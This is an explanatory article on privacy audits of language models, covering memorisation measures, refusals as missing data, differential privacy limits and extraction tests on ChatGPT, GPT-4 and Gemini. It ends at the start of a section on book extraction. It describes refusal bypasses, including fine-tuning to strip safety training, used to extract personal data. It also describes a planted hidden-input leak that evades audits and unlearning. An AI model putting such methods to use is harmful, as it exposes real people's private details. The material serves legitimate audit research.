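# Privacy audits of language models and the effect of refusals and safety training

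## What a privacy audit measures and where refusals come in

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, including web pages, books, code and forum posts, and some of that text is about real people. A privacy audit tests how much a model reveals about its training data, such as whether a user can get it to output someone's phone number, a private message, or a long passage word for word.

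Most people use language models as chat assistants, which developers train to refuse some requests. These refusals make audit results hard to interpret. If an auditor asks for a stranger's phone number and the assistant refuses, the auditor learns how the assistant responds to that request but may learn nothing about whether the model has memorized the number.

### How training text ends up inside a model

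The first stage of training is prediction. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a training document it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next becomes more probable. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

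P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises this number for the documents in the training set. The result is a base model, which continues the text when given the start of a sentence.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of further training that turn a base model into an assistant. The first teaches the model to follow instructions in a conversation. The second rewards answers that people rate highly under some set of policies, which include declining certain requests. Here, "safety training" means both phases together, though many papers say "alignment". A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to give what the user asked for.

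In principle, a model would score best on the prediction task by memorising every document it saw. Real models predict new text almost as well as their training text, and many people took this as a sign that there was little to leak. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020; formally published in 2021) showed that a model can perform this way on average and still memorise some passages. Research on extraction (getting a model to output memorised training text) largely starts from this study. It identified 604 passages copied exactly from the training data among 1,800 suspicious-looking outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. About 13% of these passages held names or contact details, according to *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021).

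Repetition in the training data strongly affects which passages a model memorizes. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo family on passages from its own training set, in a sample weighted towards repeated text. The share of passages that the models could complete rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. It also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models might complete more passages just because they are better at predicting text in general, so the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and most of those GPT-2 completed were number sequences and stock phrases.

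Counts like these still can't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of other factors, since text that people copy a lot may also be easy text. To address this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models that differed only in a set of inserted passages, and randomly chose whether each passage appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. More copies led to more memorisation, and larger models needed fewer copies. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed any memory of them.

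Training on the whole corpus several times also repeats each passage, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted a larger share of the training data from models trained for more passes. Partial repetition seems to matter too. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) links memorisation during fine-tuning to how often eight-token fragments of a passage recur elsewhere in the data.

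### Discoverable and extractable memorisation

Suppose a gardening club once put this sentence on its web page: "To join the Saturday seed swap, ring Odile Marsh on 555-0142." Suppose also that the page went into a training set and that the model memorised it. (The club, the person and the number are invented.)

An auditor who has the page can give the model its text up to and including "ring Odile Marsh on". If the model then supplies the number, the number is discoverably memorised, meaning the model produces it when given the words that preceded the number in training. Someone who has never seen the page might ask who organises seed swaps, or repeatedly feed the model scraps of ordinary web text. If any of their prompts produces the number, it is extractably memorised.

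Nasr and colleagues formalise both definitions in the 2023 paper. Gen(p) is what the model generates from a prompt p. A training string x is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training set can construct a p such that Gen(p) = x. It is discoverably memorised if Gen(p) = x for a p that directly precedes x in the training set.

An outsider can recover some passages that are not discoverable, although researchers often treat the discoverable amount as an upper limit on what an outsider could get. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Of the passages they examined, 5,010 were discoverable, and an outsider's method had recovered 1,799 of those. The same method recovered another 618 that prompting with the true prefix had missed.

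"Can construct a prompt" also doesn't specify how many tries the outsider gets. If a passage has probability p of appearing on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays negligible for any realistic number of attempts when p is tiny. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore propose calling text extractable only if a fixed procedure produces it almost certainly within a realistic number of queries. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage, even though each try starts from the true preceding words.

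*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often three open models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it, which none of these definitions covers. The longest run copied from the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompts were true prefixes, and 13 to 18 when they were ordinary sentences. With no prompt, the models reproduced about as much as with true prefixes, or more, in three of four pairings of model and corpus, though most of that text was licences, code and templates.

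### The usual test, and how an auditor checks a leak

The standard procedure tests for discoverable memorisation. The auditor takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 as the prompt, and has it generate 50 more, always taking the most probable next token. If the generated tokens exactly match the last 50 of the original, the passage counts as memorised. Fifty tokens were about 25 words in the data Carlini and colleagues used in 2022, and about 38 words by Nasr and colleagues' 2025 estimate. The number of words depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

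Audits require a long match because short ones can occur by chance. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues checked news articles written after the large public training sets were collected, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens except for quotations, and doubled that length to 50 to be safe. Cooper and colleagues later measured the error directly by running the same test on Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on and on newer ones that could not have been in its training data. With a 10-token target, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the unseen passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. With a 50-token target, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

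The length of the prompt also matters. In the 2022 study, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the sampled passages when given 50 tokens of true context and 65% when given 450. A longer prompt helps only if the model has memorized the passage, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that an auditor cannot extract an arbitrary target just by lengthening the prompt.

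Exact matching is so strict that it can understate how much training text a model reproduces. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that one model reproduces perfectly except for an ellipsis in place of a full stop. The standard test counts this as a failed extraction.

Lucky guesses are harder to rule out in privacy audits because personal details are short. Odile Marsh's number is only a few tokens long, short enough that lucky guesses are common, and a work email address is often just the person's name in a standard pattern. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, addressed this in a test on the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence. They excluded every address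 that followed a common pattern based on its owner's name. They also made up 100 employees with addresses that appear nowhere in the archive, so a model could only produce one by inventing it. The models produced none of these addresses.

A long passage also needs checking, because a model can write fluent text that only resembles something real. The cleanest check is to search the training set. Barmina and colleagues did this for every output, using a 52-terabyte index for one model. This check is possible only if the developer publishes the training data, and most developers don't, even when they publish the weights.

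An auditor who doesn't have the training set can search a stand-in. For the 2023 paper, Nasr and colleagues merged four public training collections into a nine-terabyte corpus and counted any exact 50-token match as a leak. This method misses leaks of text that was in the real training set but isn't in the stand-in. To estimate how many it missed, they manually searched the web for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, compared with 70 in the stand-in corpus. A web match is weaker proof in one respect, since it shows that the text exists but not that the developer trained on it, but a 50-token match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

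### Why an audit can come back clean

If the auditor types in the opening of the seed-swap sentence and no phone number appears, one explanation is that the model never memorised the number. Developers report such results from tests on their own training text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Google models, describes the 50-plus-50 test on a large sample and reports no personal information in the outputs that counted as memorised. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation in about a million samples, for a model trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can change the trained model.

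Another possibility is that the phone number is in the weights but safety training keeps the model from producing it. This can happen without a refusal. A chat service wraps each user message in a template that marks whose turn it is, so the model starts a new reply where a base model would have continued the sentence. Given half a sentence about a seed swap, an assistant may explain what seed swaps are, or it may refuse by saying that it can't share personal phone numbers. Nasr and colleagues found with ChatGPT in 2023 that this kind of behaviour can make a model that has memorised a great deal of text appear to have memorised almost none.

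How much refusals interfere with an audit varies widely between models. On the same request for Enron addresses, Zhang and Mireshghallah recorded refusals about 86% of the time from Qwen3-8B, 13% from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 9% from DeepSeek-V3.1. Before any further training, the three models revealed 0.5%, 5% and 15.5% of the addresses. The scores alone cannot show whether Qwen3-8B revealed so few because it refused so often or because it is by far the smallest of the three, and small models memorise less.

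Refusals also seem to depend on the kind of data. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a test of what commercial assistants disclose from their memory of a user, reports refusal rates of 31.3% for identifiers and 4.8% for preferences. The test covers remembered conversations, not training data, but if the pattern also holds for training data, audit results will be hardest to interpret for the details people most want protected.

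A refusal can still leak private information. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes trials in which models had a protected value in their prompt and received an adversarial request. The value leaked into the answer in 52 of 895 trials, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted it. An audit that counts any apology as safe would miss those 27 leaks.

The remaining explanation is an output filter, which is software outside the model that inspects a reply and blocks it or cuts it short, for instance when it matches known text. The model may have written Odile Marsh's number in full, and the filter may have removed it before the auditor saw it. In a chat window, this can be hard to distinguish from a refusal.

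### What the auditor is allowed to touch

An auditor's access determines which of these explanations they can rule out. With a chat window alone, the auditor sees only finished replies, after the template, the safety training and any filter have affected them. A programming interface lets software send thousands of prompts and often gives more control over how the model samples its replies, but the template usually remains. Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service, which further trains a private copy of the model on the customer's examples. The customer never sees the weights, but the extra training can weaken the safety training.

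An auditor who can read token probabilities can compute how likely the model is to write a phone number after a given text, without waiting for the model to write it. These probabilities also distinguish cases that a yes-or-no test treats alike. For example, a passage with probability 0.5 appears about once in two attempts, and one with probability 0.002 about once in 500. Some interfaces do not return token probabilities, and a chat model's probabilities still reflect its safety training.

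An auditor with full access to the weights can run the model without the company's filter and template. If the published weights are those of the assistant, the auditor also needs the base model to avoid the effects of safety training. The standard test requires some of the training text as well. Some developers plant artificial secrets in the training data to test for later.

Researchers have been asking for access to training data and base models for some time. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a correct audit probably has to prompt the model with its own training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues argued that the base model behind ChatGPT might not have been difficult to audit if outsiders had had access to it. Outsiders can mostly reach only the assistant, which may refuse their prompts. They can either report the refusals or use a bypass, which is any method that makes a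 model answer when its safety training would otherwise make it refuse.

Does a privacy audit have to get past refusals? Getting past them means extracting real people's details to show that it can be done, with methods that work just as well for someone who wants the details. But an audit that leaves refusals in place needs another way to tell whether a model has no such details to reveal or is only refusing to reveal them.

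## What can be concluded when a model refuses or an extraction attempt fails

When a model refuses, the audit has what statisticians call missing data, as a poll does when people decline to state their income. The conclusions the audit can support depend on how often the model refused and why.

### Refusals as missing data

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 prompts, each asking for a different piece of personal information from the training data. (The numbers are invented.) The model refuses 600 and answers 400. Four of the answers contain the real information.

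Those four leaks are 1% of the answers and 0.4% of all prompts, and the second figure is how often someone sending these prompts to the assistant would get a leak. An auditor who worries about bypasses wants to know how often the model would leak if it did not refuse, which can't be determined from either figure. That rate would be 0.4% (4 in 1,000) if none of the 600 refused prompts would have produced a leak, and 60.4% (604 in 1,000) if all of them would have. Without some assumption about the refused prompts, the results fit any rate in between.

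*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) calculates such ranges for the share of people with HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing. Careless data collection caused some of the gaps. Those gaps are unrelated to who is infected, so the analysis can set them aside, which narrows the range. In the invented audit, suppose that 200 of the 600 missing answers were due to random server errors. The auditor can drop those 200 prompts, and the range for the other 800 becomes 0.5% to 50.5%. If all 600 gaps were random, the range would shrink to a single estimate of 1%.

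Researchers often leave refusals out of their scores. For example, in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) compared how much news text different companies' models reproduce. For the GPT and Claude models, they excluded every article that drew a refusal or set off an output filter, and reported how many they excluded. The average over the remaining articles represents the full set only if the refusals were random.

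*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, also excludes refusals and reports their number, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer. That check would not help much in a privacy audit, where the most common answer is nearly always "no leak". It would count all 600 refusals as "no leak" and give 0.4% again. The auditor would learn more by trying several leak rates for the refused prompts. A rate of 5%, for instance, would add 30 leaks and bring the overall rate to 3.4%.

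### Why refusals are unlikely to be random

Statisticians often assume that data are "missing at random", which is weaker than assuming they are missing purely by chance. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) defines this as requiring that the recorded facts about each case fully explain whether its outcome is missing. In a privacy audit, this would mean that among prompts of the same recorded type, the refused ones would be no more likely to produce a leak, if answered, than the ones the model did answer.

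Even this weaker assumption can change the estimate a lot. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts asked for contact details and half for hobbies, and the model refused 480 of the contact prompts but only 120 of the hobby prompts. Suppose each half produced two of the four leaks. Then 2 of 20 contact answers leaked, or 10%, compared with 2 of 380 hobby answers, or about 0.5%. Applying each rate to all 500 prompts in its half gives an overall estimate of 5.3%, about five times the 1% that came from pooling the answers. The 10% rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 answers.

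Real refusals vary with the type of request, as the gap between identifiers and preferences in *FORGETMENOT* shows. They may also depend on factors an outside auditor can't record. If a developer's own tests show that a model leaks a certain kind of record, the developer has good reason to train the model to refuse requests for it. Even within one type of request, the refused prompts would then be more likely than the answered ones to ask for data the model would leak if it answered.

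Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured what an audit loses when it discards refusals. Their audit tested for bias, not privacy, using prompts about American and North Korean people with various mental health histories. Of three open models, only Llama 3.1 8B refused any prompts. In one of the two datasets, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, so discarding refusals removed far more replies about North Koreans.

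Putting the refusals back into the scoring did not help, because most of the automated scoring tools that could tell biased replies from unbiased ones rated a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that the model refused more often therefore appeared to be treated better. A privacy audit that counts each refusal as "no leak" would make the same mistake, since the types of data that the model refuses to reveal most often would look safest. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the scores, with a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer but then answer.

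Refusals are also easy to miscount. Kashif and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't", but in one dataset the search at first missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe. Without the fix, the North Korean refusal rate would have appeared to be 1.15 times the American rate instead of 1.76 times. In a privacy audit, the same error would record those refusals as answers that revealed no private data.

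Not every failure to disclose is a refusal. In *FORGETMENOT*, commercial assistants failed to disclose a user's details 69.5% of the time with all their memory features on, and 85.8% of the time after the researchers had deleted the memories. The paper warns against reading the rise as more refusals, because there was less to disclose after deletion.

### What zero leaks would prove

Suppose the auditor finds no leaks in n answers. If the prompts are independent and the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives a 95% upper limit on the leak rate. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect.

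With no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.3% for 1,000 answers and about 0.75% for 400. But if the model answered 400 of 1,000 prompts and refused the other 600, the 0.75% applies only to prompts like the ones it answered. With no assumption about the refusals, the rate across all 1,000 prompts could still be as high as 60%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary reports. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% report, nobody can say much about the rest.

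The rule of three also assumes that the test would have caught a leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical trials to check how thorough the detection methods were before accepting a count of zero. For language models, the wording of the prompts matters a great deal. In one setting of *FORGETMENOT*, the companion chatbot Replika disclosed no health details when asked for them directly, but disclosed them every time when the request was part of another task. An audit using only direct questions would have reported zero for those details, no matter how many questions it included. Even the combined results are not upper limits, because the researchers did not try more advanced attacks.

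Most audits also try each prompt only once. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes measuring how many attempts a leak would take. Under its definition, a service protects a set of texts at level b if an attacker needs, on average, at least 2ᵇ attempts to extract any passage of a given length from the set. That is about 1,000 attempts at b = 10 and about a million at b = 20.

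To estimate b, they feed the model the true text and record where each correct next token ranks among the model's predictions. If the correct token ranks r-th, an attacker who picks the best sampling settings for that position has at most a 1/r chance of getting it. The limit for the whole passage is the product of these fractions. Suppose the correct tokens in a five-token passage rank first, first, second, first and fifth. An auditor who always takes the most probable token will fail every time, because two of the correct tokens don't rank first. But an attacker who samples has at most a 1/10 chance per attempt, and so might get the passage in about ten tries. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that such a passage can't be extracted.

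### Differential privacy and its limit on extraction

Testing has trouble ruling out leaks behind refusals, but a developer can limit them in advance with differential privacy. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record barely changes how likely any of those models is. In its "pure" form the condition is

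P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ O]

where A is the training procedure, S and S′ are training sets that differ in one record, and O is any set of possible models. The number epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. At epsilon 0 the record has no effect at all. At epsilon 2 it can change a probability by a factor of about 7.4, and at epsilon 8 by a factor of about 3,000. Developers usually meet the condition by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise.

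Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove how far such a guarantee limits extraction. An attacker succeeds with probability at most

1 − f(k)

where k is the best chance of guessing the secret without the model, using everything else the attacker knows. The function f describes how hard it is to tell from a finished model whether a particular record was in its training data. Anyone who tries will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a record that was there. If their false-alarm rate is k, f(k) is the lowest miss rate they can achieve.

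The proof treats an extraction attack as a test of this kind, in which outputting the secret counts as concluding that the record was in the training data. On a model trained without the record, the attack can succeed only by guessing, so its false-alarm rate is at most k. Its miss rate on a model trained with the record must then be at least f(k), so its success rate is at most 1 − f(k). Under pure differential privacy and for small k, this limit is about e^ε × k.

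Without the model, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit code that appears once in the training data, so k = 0.0001. At epsilon 2, the limit on the chance of extraction is about 0.07%. At epsilon 8 it is about 30%, which is not much protection. For a six-digit code at epsilon 8, the limit is about 0.3%.

Extra guesses and extra copies weaken the limit. For an attacker who may submit ten guesses, k is 0.001. The limit then rises to about 0.7% at epsilon 2, and at epsilon 8 it exceeds 99.9%, which rules out almost nothing. If the code appears in two records, the guarantee for the pair is only as strong as one with twice the epsilon, so the limit for a single guess at epsilon 2 rises from 0.07% to about 0.5%. Models memorise repeated text most readily, so a developer who relies on differential privacy has good reason to remove duplicates first.

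The limit is the same whether or not the model refuses. It holds for every way of querying the released model, including refusal bypasses, unlimited prompts, prompts that build on earlier replies, and any sampling settings. It also holds against an attacker who reads the weights. Che and colleagues prove that later changes to the model cannot raise the limit unless they use the private data again. This applies whether a developer adds safety training or a customer removes it. The limit does not hold against someone who watched the training process, and it protects only the data used in the private training. A developer who fine-tunes privately on customer emails gets no guarantee about web pages from the earlier training.

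Che and colleagues show that an artificial procedure can reach the limit exactly, so nobody can prove a lower one from the guarantee alone. Language models seem to stay far below it. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, with epsilon between 0.05 and 16, they extracted none of the secrets they had planted, even those that appeared eight times. Without differential privacy, the same model's memorisation score for a secret rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight.

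*VaultGemma* supports the same conclusion, having detected no memorisation in a model trained with differential privacy from the start. That model used an older design and training recipe, which without differential privacy had led to more memorisation than the newest one. The test found no memorisation in about a million samples, so by the rule of three, the rate for that test is below roughly three in a million.

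### Secrets that are easy to guess

Differential privacy protects a secret much less when an attacker has a good chance of guessing it without the model. For example, if an attacker could guess a work email address correctly half the time, the limit on the probability of extracting it at epsilon 2 would be 93%.

Liu and colleagues argue from cases like this that differential privacy gives a false sense of security about extraction. They point out that it limits how much the model improves on a guess, while an extraction attack needs only the right output. They calculate that the guarantee fails to control extraction at any epsilon once the chance of guessing the text passes one third. Che and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but show that if an attacker extracts a secret with high probability from a model that meets the guarantee, the secret must have been easy to guess. In their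 attack setups, Liu and colleagues count queries, while Che and colleagues allow any number of queries but limit the final list of guesses.

Which view matters more depends on the harm. If an attacker could have worked out an email address from a staff list, the model has added little risk. But Liu and colleagues also consider copyright, and being easy to predict does not make a famous book's text free to copy.

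Che and colleagues also measured how often lucky guesses could be mistaken for leaks, using a privately trained Pythia-410m at epsilon 4. Guessing without the trained model reproduced 32.1% of secrets whose most likely value had a better than 1 in 545 chance. It reproduced none of 39 harder secrets, which puts the true rate for those below 7.4% with 95% confidence.

### When memorisation scores and extraction disagree

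All of this helps only if the developer trained the model with differential privacy. An ordinary model has no epsilon to put into the formula, so an auditor whose attacks fail may use a memorisation score instead. Most such scores use the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the text being tested. High probabilities seem to suggest memorisation, and a refusal cannot directly block the measurement.

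Che and colleagues prove that neither these scores nor extractability determines the other. A text can score high and be nearly impossible to extract, or score no higher than if the model had never seen it and still be extractable in full. They compare extractability with the average difference in score between models trained with the text and models trained without it.

A text can score high and still resist extraction. Suppose a language has 16 tokens and a secret is four tokens long. Before training, the model gives every token the same probability. After training, it narrows each position to four equally likely tokens, one of which is correct. The correct token's probability has risen from 1/16 to 1/4, so the score is evidence that the model has learned something about the secret. But the secret is one of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely sequences, so an attacker with 16 guesses finds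 it 6.25% of the time.

A small model that the researchers trained on such data behaved almost exactly this way. It ranked the true sequence 26th of 256, so 16 guesses missed it. In Pythia-410m, 16 guesses found the secret in 1 of 16 trials, although a score-based test perfectly distinguished the planted secrets from unseen text. Whether ordinary training ever produces this pattern by itself is an open question.

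The reverse case is more worrying for an auditor. The model assigns the same probabilities along the private document as it would if the document had never influenced it, so every score of this kind is zero. But the model outputs the secret when given a particular input that appears nowhere in the document, and an auditor who does not know that input has no reason to try it.

Che and colleagues planted leaks of this kind in two open models with about 1.5 billion parameters each, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The hidden input produced the secret at least 98% of the time. The standard extraction test prompts a model with the document's opening words, which never produced the secret, so both models would have passed. The researchers then applied methods meant to make the models forget the secret, continuing until a standard check indicated success. The hidden input still produced the secret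 at least 81% of the time.

Membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a text was in its training data, worked better on long secrets than on short ones. When set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen texts, the best of the commonly used tests detected between 8% and 23% of secrets that were one or two tokens long, and at least 94% of those that were 16 tokens long. A method that trains comparison models, and so needs more computation, detected secrets of every length. But when the researchers hid the leak in the software serving the model and left the weights unchanged, even this method did no better than chance.

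Only someone who controls the training run, such as a dishonest developer or a compromised fine-tuning service, can carry out this attack. Adding documents to another party's training data isn't enough, because the scores rise and reveal the private document once the model also trains on it in the normal way. Even with control of the training run, ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce the scores to zero. Compared with the same secret planted openly, the scores were 8 to 19 times smaller for two-token secrets and about half as large for twelve-token secrets.

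Audit results can be misleading even when nobody is trying to sabotage the audit. For example, ChatGPT's refusals hid text that Nasr and colleagues knew it had memorised. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that, after ordinary fine-tuning, neither memorisation scores nor membership inference reliably predicted which training examples an auditor could extract.

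## Extraction tests on deployed chatbots

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got past ChatGPT's safety training and found that it produced distinct pieces of memorised text at a higher rate than any of the open models they compared it with. It had looked more private than all of them on the usual tests. Later tests on other companies' chatbots have also recovered memorised text, in amounts that vary enormously with the model, the method and the text.

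### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues first used a method that had worked on base models. They prompted each model with short random snippets of Wikipedia and searched its output for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in known training text. In the models with public weights, between 0.03% and 1.4% of the output tokens were in such runs.

They then tried gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. In 50 million tokens of output, the memorised share was only 0.02%, slightly below that of the smallest model they had tested, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models tend to memorise more, but gpt-3.5-turbo seemed much too capable for a very small size to explain the low share.

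OpenAI also offered a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations. At least 0.85% of its output was copied text, about 40 times the chat model's share. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had not disclosed either model's size or training, and a chat template alone can stop a model from simply continuing a snippet. To find out whether the chat model had memorised the text too, the researchers had to make it output that text.

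The researchers extracted the text with a bypass that pushed the model out of its conversational style until it wrote like a base model. The share of its output copied from training data rose about 150-fold, to roughly three times the sibling model's. They extracted over 10,000 distinct passages with $200 worth of queries, and the 2025 version of the study reports 27,171 for the same amount. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, exceeded 4,000.

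More than 93% of these passages appeared only once in all the output, which suggests that the researchers had seen only a small part of the total. Similarly, if 93 of the 100 butterflies in a net are each the only one of their species there, the next butterfly caught will probably be a new species. Good–Turing estimation, a formal version of this reasoning, put the total at 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences at least.

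The researchers think even this estimate is far too low. When they used the same method on GPT-Neo 6B, where they could generate far more text, the estimate stabilised only after about 500 million extracted examples. If ChatGPT followed GPT-Neo's curve, it would have memorised hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. That figure depends on two quite different models behaving alike, so it is much less certain than the count of passages.

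### Personal information in the outputs

To see how much of this was personal, Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs for phone and fax numbers, email and street addresses, social media handles, and names with birthdays. They looked up each detail in their stand-in corpus to exclude any that the model had made up. They confirmed memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% really did.

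The 2025 version reports a lower figure, 9.5% of 15,309 outputs, but that figure covers only phone numbers and email addresses found by automatic pattern detection, which the researchers warn is not perfectly reliable.

Both percentages describe the model's output after the bypass. They don't measure how often an ordinary ChatGPT user would have seen a stranger's phone number, or what share of the personal information in the training data the model had memorised.

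The 16.9% also includes only details that the researchers could confirm in the stand-in corpus. If Odile Marsh's real phone number appeared only on a gardening club page that the corpus missed, it would have counted as an invention. The manual web search found about twice as many copied outputs as the corpus lookup did, though part of that gap may exist because the manual search also accepted nearly identical text.

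With 200 gigabytes of reference text instead of nine terabytes, the researchers would have recognised slightly under 20% of the memorised text they found. An auditor could therefore report a low leak rate only because their reference collection is small.

### Asking plainly for memorised text

The bypass gave the researchers a list of passages that ChatGPT had certainly memorised, which outsiders almost never have for a commercial model. To check the standard test, they took the 1,000 longest passages, gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest.

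The chat model supplied the exact ending 3.5% of the time and came within five tokens of it another 4% of the time. The sibling model supplied the exact ending for 75% of the same passages. The two models probably had different later training, so the text most likely came from their shared pre-training and was not erased by the later training.

The failures did not necessarily look like privacy refusals. In one example, the researchers asked the chat model to continue a sentence about the BBC that stopped just before the number of staff. The model apologised that the user had not given complete information about that number, and began to discuss the BBC. An auditor searching the replies for statements about privacy would not have counted this one as a refusal.

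For these passages, the standard test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) was 3.5% on the chat model and 75% on its sibling model. If an auditor tries ten memorised passages, each with an independent 3.5% chance of being extracted, the auditor will see no leaks about 70% of the time (0.965¹⁰). With a sensitivity of 75%, the chance of missing all ten is about one in a million.

Low sensitivity also weakens the limit that the rule of three provides. If 1,000 randomly chosen training passages produce no leaks, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of leaks under that test. The auditor must divide this by the test's sensitivity to get a limit on the share of passages the model has memorised. That limit is 0.4% at a sensitivity of 75% but 8.6% at 3.5%, so a model that leaks nothing in the test could still have memorised more than 80 of every 1,000 passages.

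An auditor with access only to the chat model can't make this correction, because measuring the sensitivity requires a list of passages that the model is known to have memorised. The 3.5% figure applies to long passages in one model from 2023, and may not hold for short personal details or for other chatbots.

### GPT-4, Gemini and a second bypass

The 2025 version of the study extends the tests to two other production models. The bypass that had worked well on gpt-3.5-turbo failed on GPT-4. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues report that it disrupted the model's normal behaviour in 44% of 3,750 outputs. But only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were copied text, which came from 23 training documents.

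These results may not mean that GPT-4 and Gemini had memorised less, because the same bypass can fail on a model that has memorised a lot. The researchers also tried it on 12 open models, and it disrupted all of them but almost never led to memorised text. With Pythia 6.9B it did so in less than 0.05% of cases, although simple Wikipedia snippets had already drawn more than a million distinct memorised sequences from that model.

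In a second bypass, the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the chat behaviour of GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, then prompted the models with Wikipedia snippets as before. The copied share of GPT-4's output rose from 0.6% to between 5% and 11%, depending on the fine-tuning examples, so an auditor who stopped after the first bypass would have badly underestimated it. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the share rose from 0.08% to between 4% and 17%. The count excluded any text that was in the fine-tuning examples.

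After fine-tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo also did better on the plain test, completing more than 75% of the memorised passages that the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning data. This was close to its sibling model's result in 2023. It is strong evidence that the chat model's original 3.5% reflected its chat behaviour, because a brief round of fine-tuning on other text is very unlikely to have taught it those passages.

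The two bypasses produced different kinds of text. With the first, 9.5% of outputs contained phone numbers or email addresses. After fine-tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo copied far more text overall, but only 3 of 1,000 outputs contained phone numbers or email addresses, as did 2 of 1,000 from fine-tuned GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the outputs may differ in length and in other ways. Still, an audit that reported only the total amount of copied text would have missed the difference most relevant to privacy.

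Even fine-tuning seems to leave some memorised text unextractable. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2 70B, which Meta has published in both base and chat versions. Copied text made up 4.1% of the base model's output and none of the chat version's. Fine-tuning the chat version raised its figure to at most 1.4%.

OpenAI has patched the original flaw in ChatGPT, but the researchers expect extraction through fine-tuning to be harder to prevent without major changes to the service. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) extends this work to copyrighted books and to later models, including GPT-4o.

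### Whole books from four chatbots

Most of the passages above are no longer than a page. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots would reproduce entire books. They tried 13 books on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book.

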